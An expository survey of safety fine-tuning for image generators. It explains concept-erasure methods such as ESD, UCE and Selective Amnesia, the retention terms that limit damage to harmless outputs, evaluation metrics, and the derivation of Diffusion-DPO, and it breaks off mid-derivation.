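# Preserving generative capability in safety fine-tuning of image generators: contrastive and other retention terms

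## Text-to-image models, unsafe outputs and safety fine-tuning

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. The technology spread quickly after 2022, when Stability AI published the trained weights of Stable Diffusion and anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it at home. Stable Diffusion and its successors can also produce content their developers don't want, such as nudity and gore. Safety fine-tuning is further training, after the main training run, that aims to prevent this. The developer lists the unwanted kinds of content, called unsafe concepts, and trains the model not to depict them. This usually makes the model worse at harmless requests too, and much research now tries to explain that loss and find additions to the training that limit it.

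### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most open image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training starts from an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$. The training program draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a random time $t$ between 0 (a clean image) and 1 (pure noise), and blends image and noise into $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows as $t$ rises. The network receives the blend, the time and the caption, and outputs its estimate $\hat{\epsilon}_\theta$ of the noise. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, give the training loss in its common form, the average squared gap between the noise added and the noise predicted:

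$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t,\,c}\left[\lVert \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The gap inside the brackets is the denoising error. A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of an image under a prompt, so researchers also use the denoising error as a proxy, treating lower error as higher likelihood. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, relies on this proxy when researchers apply it to images.

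Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the sampler, the program that drives the network, subtracts the prediction to get a rough estimate of the clean image. The sampler then adds back slightly less noise than before and calls the network again, repeating this for some tens of rounds to produce the image. The prompt affects every round because a text encoder turns the words into vectors that the network uses in each prediction. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

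Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, predict a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move along a path towards a clean one. The training loss is again a squared error, between the predicted velocity and the true one.

### Where unsafe images come from

Training on this scale takes more captioned images than anyone can look through. LAION-5B, the best-known public collection, has 5.86 billion image-text pairs. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how the non-profit LAION assembled it from an archive of the public web, taking the link to each image and the website's alternative text for it. Researchers later found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the collection. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which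 also notes that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclose training on parts of it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had compared the links with lists of known illegal material and removed 2,236 of them, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). It is hard to tell which newer models depend on such data, since developers have become more guarded about what they train on.

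An image generator can still produce new illegal images after such images are removed from its training data. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that tracks child abuse imagery online, explains that a model can combine concepts it has learned separately, such as "child" and "sexual activity", into an image that appeared nowhere in its training data. A model can likewise produce violent images by combining blood, weapons and people, all of which occur in innocent photographs.

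Image generators can also produce unsafe images without an unsafe prompt, meaning a text request for an unsafe concept. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) cite research in which image generators sexualised people who looked female more often than people who looked male, and suggest sexual images in the training data as a likely cause.

### How widely people misuse open models

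Hawkins and his co-authors counted almost 35,000 variants of open models, fine-tuned and shared by users, that depict identifiable people. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the 2,000 examined more closely targeted women. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites that host models and found 23,947 that their makers advertised for purposes the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. About three quarters were for sexual content and only about 4% for violent content. The total counts each version and each copy separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller. About 12% of the models remained available after the site that first hosted them had banned them.

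Those counts cover models and give little information about how people use them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They found 24,105 nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, more than half of which showed people who were not celebrities. A commercial detector attributed over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. Child abuse imagery is growing too. Between January and June 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 such images made with AI, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

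*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) covers more than 40 million images posted to Civitai, the model-sharing site that hosts most of the deepfake variants Hawkins and colleagues counted. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of this data, the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This is the broadest figure but also the hardest to interpret. Much of the flagged content will be adult material that harms no identifiable person, so the figure is better evidence of demand than of abuse. Closed systems have also had failures, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, xAI's hosted assistant, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

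Most of the variants depicting real people are LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the addition is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the adapter has rank 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making a deepfake adapter takes about 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

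*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains rank-4 adapters that steer Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content. Each adapter takes roughly two hours to train on a single GPU.

### Four places to act

To prevent unsafe outputs, a developer can intervene in the training data, at the prompt or the finished image, during sampling, or in the model's weights. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) divides the field similarly.

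Data filtering removes unsafe images before a model is trained. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset unrelated to the study by Wang, Xu and Lin, discarded any image flagged by at least one of several classifiers, accepting some false positives to miss fewer unsafe images. Together with an earlier check against a vetted list, this removed 2.1% of the pool and left 118.6 million images. A manual inspection of the nearest neighbours of some known explicit images found nothing further, though the paper does not guarantee full coverage. Filtering also cannot make an existing model safer unless the model is retrained from scratch.

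Filters around the model take fewer resources than changing the model itself. A prompt filter scores the request before sampling starts, and an output filter examines the finished image, as Stable Diffusion's bundled safety checker does.

Guidance steers the image during sampling. At each step, the sampler normally runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference, which brings the image closer to the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion (2023) also steers the image away from a description of unsafe content, without changing the network's weights.

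The remaining option is to change the model's weights. Some methods use a formula to compute an edit to the network's attention layers. Others, including safety fine-tuning, continue training the network with a new loss.

All four safeguards can work together while a model runs only on its developer's servers. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model also chooses the code around it and can leave out the filters and the guidance. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, either by choosing the training data or by changing the weights later. Zheng and colleagues design their method for this setting, where an attacker has the weights and can use any prompt.

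Developers of open models apply safety measures to both the training data and the trained model. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind the FLUX models, filters pornography and known abuse material out of its training data, then runs several rounds of targeted fine-tuning. The model card for its *FLUX.2 dev*, whose weights anyone can download, lists mitigations at the same two stages.

Retraining can in principle undo a weight change and bring an erased concept back, so Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model. That is a large exclusion, because a user can train a LoRA adapter in an evening with a few dozen images. Safety fine-tuning of an open model hinders people who download it and type prompts, but it may not stop a determined user who retrains it.

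### Why harmless requests suffer

Suppose a developer classifies violence as unsafe. Of the prompts "a man threatening his neighbour with a kitchen knife" and "a cook slicing bread with a kitchen knife", only the first asks for an unsafe image. The model cannot both follow that prompt and be safe, so safety fine-tuning is meant to reduce prompt fidelity, which is how closely an image matches its prompt, for the first prompt.

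The cook prompt is safe, meaning that it does not ask for an unsafe concept. A picture that follows it faithfully is already safe, so the two aims do not conflict. If the fine-tuned model puts a spoon in the cook's hand instead, or blurs the kitchen, the picture is worse for users and no one is safer. The same is true of any loss on a safe prompt.

This still happens because the model uses the same weights for both requests. Both pictures contain a knife, hands and a kitchen, so an update that makes the threat less likely can also make the bread knife less likely. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a kitchen with knives is harmless but a scene of harassment with a knife is not, so the model has to tell them apart by the rest of the scene. They also point out that a loss that uses only unsafe prompts rewards images that ignore the text, which may weaken the model's general ability to follow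 prompts.

The remedy is a retention term, an extra part of the loss meant to keep behaviour on safe prompts unchanged. Behaviour is usually compared with that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before safety fine-tuning.

Which prompts count as safe depends on the developer's list of unsafe content. If the list includes nudity, an art student's request for a classical nude is unsafe, and the model's failure to produce it is intended, so retention terms are not meant to prevent it. If nudity is not on the list, the request is safe, and the same failure is the kind of damage that retention terms are meant to prevent.

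### Measures of safety and quality

Four measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | What it captures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate probability (IP) | The share of generated images that automatic classifiers flag as unsafe | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | How far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, judged by the statistics of features that a vision network extracts from both | Lower |
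| CLIPScore | How well an image matches its prompt, judged by CLIP, a model that encodes images and text in a shared space | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | The perceptual distance between two images, computed from a vision network's internal features | Lower, where the images should look alike |

LPIPS works well for measuring retention because it compares images one to one. An experimenter can give the reference model and the fine-tuned model the same safe prompt and starting noise, and a small distance between the two images means fine-tuning has changed the output little.

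Liu and colleagues report baseline scores for Stable Diffusion v1.5 before any safety training. Its IP was 0.36 on I2P, a public set of 4,703 unsafe prompts, and 0.51 on test prompts they generated with a language model. On 3,000 captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, its IP was 0.06, though the classifiers may have flagged some safe images by mistake. On the same captions, its FID was 69.77 and its CLIPScore was 33.52. Safety fine-tuning should lower the IP on unsafe prompts and leave the FID and CLIPScore on the COCO captions roughly unchanged. Reporting only the IP would be misleading, because a model that returned a plain grey square for every prompt could score close to zero.

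## How erasing concepts damages unrelated images

Before researchers applied preference training to safety, they mostly tried to erase unsafe concepts by name. An erasure method changes a trained model's weights so that prompts containing a chosen word or phrase, such as "nudity", no longer produce that concept. The best-known methods date from 2023, and many of their tests concern artists' styles rather than unsafe content. These methods remain standard points of comparison. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE as baselines.

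### ESD: steering away from a concept

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs no training images, only the name of the concept. The training program keeps the frozen reference model beside the copy it is training. At each step the copy generates a half-finished image for the prompt $c$, say "nudity". The reference model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is roughly what the word "nudity" adds to the picture, and ESD subtracts it to get a target:

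$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{target}} = \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\right]$$

Training shrinks the gap between the copy's prediction for "nudity" and this target. $\eta$ sets the steering strength and is usually 1. After 1,000 training steps with one image per step, including the word in a prompt steers the copy's images away from nudity.

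The loss covers only the prompt being erased and does nothing to preserve the predictions for other prompts, a weakness that *CRCE* (2025) also points out. ESD therefore has no retention term, and its only protection for other images is the choice of layers to train. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's vectors enter the network, and ESD-u trains the other layers. Gandikota and his co-authors recommend ESD-x for artists' styles, since its effect then depends on the artist's name appearing in the prompt. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. But ESD-u's wider effect can also damage other images. When they used it to erase Van Gogh, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

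Erasing nudity with ESD-u looked almost harmless on the usual measures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts, and ESD-u cut this to 134. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, and the match between images and captions barely changed.

In a less reassuring second experiment, the same researchers trained ten ESD-u models, each to erase one kind of object, and tested whether an image classifier could recognise the objects in their images. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the nine objects that each model should have kept. Erasing "French horn" did the most harm, reducing accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%. Some erasures were also incomplete. The model trained to erase churches often removed the crosses but left the building. These results do not contradict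 those for the nudity eraser, which is a different model, but they show that ESD-u can cause substantial damage. COCO captions are a fairly lenient test for such damage.

Later researchers found similar problems. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout and meaning of other images. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses ESD-x because training beyond the cross-attention layers can significantly degrade the remaining concepts. ESD's basic idea is still used despite these problems. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, which applies ESD's loss to the velocity predictions of flow-matching models such as FLUX.

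### The first retention terms

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Concept Ablation, which trains a model to draw something else in place of the erased concept. The user chooses this replacement, called the anchor concept, which is usually a broader category. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor is "cat". The researchers generate 1,000 cat pictures from 200 prompts, add noise to them, and train the model to make the same prediction for "a photo of a Grumpy Cat" as for "a photo of a cat".

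This could damage images of ordinary cats, because the word "cat" appears in both prompts. Kumari and her co-authors therefore add the normal diffusion training loss on the cat pictures with their original prompts. This early retention term covers only the anchor. After they erased Van Gogh, some images in the style of Monet were still slightly worse.

They also tried the most obvious approach, raising the denoising error on pictures of the unwanted concept while penalising large changes to the weights. With longer training, the model's pictures gradually turned into noise. The approach also damaged related concepts. Erasing the Star Wars robot R2D2 this way harmed BB8, another robot from the films, more than Concept Ablation did. Raising the error trains the model away from the concept without giving it a target to produce instead, and noise is one way to satisfy the loss.

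Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, borrowed from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Their method maximises the following sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_q \mid c_f)\right] \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_r \mid c_r)\right]$$

The first part trains the model to draw a substitute image $x_q$ for the prompt $c_f$ that it should forget. The second penalises each weight $\theta_i$ for moving away from its original value $\theta_i^*$. The factor $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information and measures how strongly that weight affects the likelihood of the model's images, so changes to important weights are penalised more. The third part, replay, trains the model on images $x_r$ that it generated beforehand for prompts $c_r$ it should remember. Heng and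 Soh replace the likelihoods with a bound computed from the denoising error.

Heng and Soh first used the Fisher penalty alone and found that the model slowly lost its ability to draw the things it was meant to keep. This may be because the Fisher information $F_i$ scores each weight separately, at the model's starting weights, while an image depends on many weights changing together. Replay measures the images directly, so the loss rises if they get worse. Kumari and colleagues had ruled out methods that need the Fisher information as requiring too much computation for large models. Heng and Soh reduced the computation enough to apply the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by keeping one number per weight and estimating it from generated images.

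SPM (semi-permeable membrane) limits the size of the change to the model. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, describe it as training one-dimensional adapters instead of the whole model. These adapters are rank-1 LoRA-style updates, with a quarter as many trainable parameters as rank-4 adapters.

### UCE: editing the weights with a formula

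Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new weights directly, without training, in under a minute (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). It changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, which turn the prompt's text vectors into the "keys" and "values" that the image layers use. The keys determine which parts of the image a word affects, and the values determine what the word contributes there.

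The user supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the text vectors of those concepts and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix. Each erased concept gets a new target output $v_i^*$. For nudity this is the output that the original matrix gives for an empty prompt, and for an artist it is the output for a general word such as "art". The new matrix $W$ minimises

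$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The second sum is a retention term, and it names exactly what to keep. Because $W$ enters only through squares, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

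The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, so UCE adds every coordinate direction of that space to the preserve list. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this also gives some general protection to unlisted concepts.

The formula makes it possible to see exactly how damage spreads. Take the simplest case, with one concept $c$ to erase, no named concepts to preserve, and the coordinate directions included with weight $\lambda$. For the text vector $e$ of any other word, the output then changes by

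$$W e - W^{\text{old}} e = \frac{c^\top e}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\left(v^* - W^{\text{old}} c\right)$$

The numerator $c^\top e$ measures how much the two vectors overlap. A word with no overlap keeps its old output. If a word's vector lies close to that of "nudity", as the vector for "swimsuit" might, its output shifts by most of the change made to "nudity". Adding the word to the preserve list moves its output back toward the original, but someone has to identify the word first.

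UCE did little damage to unrelated images when it erased only a few concepts. In the experiment that erased one object at a time, accuracy on the other nine was 79.8%, slightly above the original model's 78.2%, even with no named concepts to preserve. When erasing nudity, UCE changed COCO images about half as much as ESD-u did, with an LPIPS of 0.12 against 0.23. But it reduced detected nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, so its smaller effect on unrelated images may come partly from weaker erasure.

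The results were different for long lists. The UCE paper describes a test that erased some of 1,000 artists, preserved the rest, and evaluated the edited model on COCO captions.

| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
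| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

FID and CLIPScore suggest little harm when up to 100 artists are erased, though the rising LPIPS shows that individual images were already changing. With 500 erased, the model had lost much of its general ability, as measured on captions unrelated to painters. The preserve list also shrinks as the erase list grows, which makes the last rows a harsher test. Even when the researchers erased only 10 artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to leave the styles of artists on neither list almost unchanged.

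According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE extends UCE by training a LoRA adapter for each concept and then combining the adapters, and it can erase up to 100 concepts.

### Shared features, shared weights

Overlap between text vectors is one cause. The other, which explains the kitchen-knife example, is that safe and unsafe images share visual features, and the model generates both with the same weights. For example, a nude and a photograph of a swimmer both contain bare skin and many of the same poses, and a wound and a bowl of tomato soup are both red and wet.

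Park and his co-authors illustrate the problem using an image of a naked woman in a forest. If training only pushes the model away from that image, the loss doesn't specify which part is unwanted, so the model may get worse at generating women and forests as well as nudity. Training on pairs is meant to resolve this ambiguity by adding a second image that keeps the woman and the forest but removes the nudity.

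The ESD experiments give some direct evidence about where the sharing happens. Gandikota and his co-authors compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed in both cases. Changing the self-attention layers therefore affects cars whether or not the prompt names them, including in pictures where the car is incidental.

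Edits to the cross-attention layers do less damage because they depend on particular words, but other words can still bring the concept back. Kumari and colleagues found that their model still produced Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* from its title after they erased his name. Park and colleagues make the same point about "naked" and "erotic" after "nudity" is erased. Edits to the other layers change the visual concept itself, but they also change everything that resembles it.

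Liu and colleagues trained a separate safety adapter for each of seven categories of unsafe content and tested each adapter on all seven. The adapter for hateful content reduced IP on self-harm prompts from 0.59 to 0.16, and on sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11. They attribute this to visual features that the categories share, such as the blood in both violent and self-harm scenes, but each adapter may simply have learned to make scenes milder in general. Either way, training on one kind of image strongly changed others that were not in the training set. This was useful here because the other categories were also unsafe, but nothing confines such changes to unsafe images.

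### Erasing 723 concepts

The supplement to Liu and colleagues' AlignGuard paper gives the clearest demonstration of the damage. They ran ESD-u and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 723 harmful concepts to erase, in seven categories, and then again with only the category names, such as "violence" and "hate". For comparison, they included Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the image during sampling. In the table, IP is measured on test prompts from CoProV2, which they generated from the same concepts, and FID and CLIPScore are measured on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. FID rises when the sample is smaller, so these values are not comparable with those in the UCE paper.

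| Method | Concepts listed | IP (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 | 0.27 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 7 | 0.22 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 7 | 0.33 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| SLD | 723 | 0.28 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 723 | 0.10 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 723 | 0.02 | 245.36 | 3.06 |

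Liu and colleagues conclude that a ruined model also scores as safe. UCE with 723 concepts has the safest IP score in the table, with only 2% of its images flagged, but its CLIPScore of 3.06 means that its pictures had almost nothing to do with the captions, and its FID shows that they no longer resembled photographs. ESD-u was less badly affected but still lost over 40% of its CLIPScore.

Even that safety score is unreliable. On the human-written I2P prompts, the ruined UCE model had an IP of 0.25, not far below the 0.30 it had with seven names. It is unclear why, but the classifiers that compute IP are meant for recognisable pictures, and their results on unrecognisable ones may mean very little.

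The contents of the list probably made matters worse, because the concepts that Liu and colleagues attach to their example prompts include "knife", "cut", "fight" and "monster", which also appear in harmless requests. For UCE, there may also be a geometric reason. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each word of a prompt as a vector of 768 numbers, so 723 concepts could cover nearly every independent direction in the space. The vector for an ordinary word would then probably overlap with those of concepts on the erase list.

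Neither method was designed for this many concepts, and Liu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, which trained on the same 723 concepts without collapsing. But the UCE researchers' results with 500 and 1,000 artists are consistent with theirs, so poor settings alone probably don't explain the collapse.

The runs with seven names are the fairer comparison, and Liu and colleagues use them in their main results. The damage in these runs was much milder, and both models remained usable. FID rose by about two or three points for both methods. Prompt fidelity fell more with ESD-u, which lost 3.9 points of CLIPScore, than with UCE, which lost 1.5. ESD-u also suppressed more unsafe content, but 22% of its images for the unsafe prompts were still flagged (an IP of 0.22), compared with 33% of UCE's.

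### Steering during sampling instead

SLD held up with 723 concepts because it doesn't change the weights. Such methods do much the same subtraction as ESD, but at every sampling step, where they estimate what an unsafe description would add to the picture and subtract a multiple of that from the prediction. The size of the multiple creates its own trade-off, which Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Concept Removal Guidance*. On P4D, a set of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards, 91% of images were unsafe with SLD at its medium setting, against 85% with no guidance. The maximum setting lowered this to 79%, but CLIPScore on COCO captions fell from 30.83 to 29.31, and FID, measured here against the original model's images, rose from 57.09 to 62.59. Their own method, CRG, estimates at each step how strongly the unwanted concept is present and corrects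 the prediction only above a threshold, by an amount that grows with the excess. This reduced the unsafe share to 2.6%, with an FID of 36.05 and a CLIPScore of 30.85, so much of SLD's trade-off seems to come from applying guidance where it isn't needed. CRG still depends on a user-written list of unwanted terms, and Choi and colleagues warn that subtle or adaptive prompts may get past it.

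## Preference optimisation for diffusion models

The usual way to train a model on pairs of safe and unsafe images is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed for language models (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators later that year as Diffusion-DPO. In safety fine-tuning, the safe image in each pair is the preferred one and the unsafe image is the rejected one. The derivation shows how the method limits damage to the model and why the loss can fall while the model gets worse.

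### From preferences to a loss

The starting point is a person choosing between two images. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, assumes that each image $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,c)$ for the prompt $c$, called its reward. The chance that a person prefers image $x^w$ (the winner) to image $x^l$ (the loser) depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

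Here $\sigma$ without a subscript is the sigmoid function, not the noise level $\sigma_t$. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to earn high rewards. A reward model is reliable only for outputs like those in its training data, so they also penalised the generator for moving away from the reference model:

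$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

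This problem has an exact solution. Merging the two terms into one logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*\big) + \beta \log Z(c), \qquad p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $p^*$ add up to one. It does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $p^*$ itself. This is the reference model with each image's probability scaled according to its reward. If one image's reward is 2 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise 7.4-fold when $\beta = 1$, but only 1.2-fold when $\beta = 10$.

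Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, since it is a sum over every possible image. Rafailov and his co-authors avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Both images in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same $Z(c)$, which cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Only the probabilities under the two models remain. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$, and making the recorded choices as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

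$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales the step, starting at one half and shrinking towards zero once the model favours the preferred output by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weight.

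### Replacing likelihoods with denoising errors

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the likelihoods in the DPO loss are intractable for diffusion models, because a diffusion model reaches an image through a path of $T$ noisy versions and many paths can end at the same image. A language model, by contrast, gives the probability of a text directly.

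Diffusion-DPO therefore assigns the reward to the whole denoising path, and penalises the divergence between the two models' paths instead of between their finished images. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the path divergence is an upper bound on the image divergence, so this penalty is at least as strict as one on the images. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its denoising steps, so its logarithm is a sum over those steps.

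The loss now contains an average over paths and steps inside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss. Training can lower this bound by drawing one step at random and multiplying by $T$, without going through the whole path.

Working out which paths the model would have taken to a given image is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the image, as in ordinary training. Park and colleagues mark this substitution as an approximation in their version of the derivation. The final loss is therefore a bound on an approximation of the DPO loss.

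Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and both models use the same variance $s_t^2$. Comparing their probabilities then amounts to asking whose mean lies closer to the correct mean $\mu$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the result as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\right] = \frac{1}{2 s_t^2}\left(\lVert \mu - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu - \mu_\theta \rVert^2\right)$$

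For a given noisy image, the mean is a linear function of the predicted noise, so these squared distances are proportional to denoising errors. Let $e_\theta(x) = \lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$ be the trained model's error on image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\big[\big(e_\theta(x^w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^w)\big) - \big(e_\theta(x^l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\big)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \kappa = \beta T \omega_t$$

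The weight $\omega_t$ depends on the noise level, though developers often treat it as a constant. A training step needs only four noise predictions, one from each model for each image.

The first difference in the brackets is negative if training has made the preferred image more likely, and the second is positive if training has made the rejected image less likely. Both changes increase the argument of the sigmoid and reduce the loss. Liu et al. use the same signs in AlignGuard. Park et al. print a plus sign before the last term, $e_{\text{ref}}(x^l)$, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, the loss could be close to zero before training began, leaving almost no gradient.

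Published values of $\beta$ are hard to compare, and a $\beta$ of 500 in one paper may be no stronger than a $\beta$ of 1 in another. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the full product $\beta T \omega$, while Liu and his co-authors write only $\beta$ and absorb $T$ and $\omega$ into it. The scale also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared error over all the numbers in an image.

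### What beta does

In the objective with the KL penalty, a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. In the loss, $\beta$ determines how far apart the two errors must move before a pair has little further effect on training. With a scale $\kappa$ of 1,000, a gap of 0.0025 between the two changes in error brings the argument of the sigmoid to 2.5 and reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to about 0.08. With a scale of 100, the gap would have to be ten times as large to reduce the weight as much, so the model would have to change much more.

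But $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out. Let $\Delta$ be the margin, meaning the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which equals $-\beta/2$ at the start, so a small $\beta$ also means small steps. If training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient is smaller than some threshold $\tau$, the final margin is

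$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

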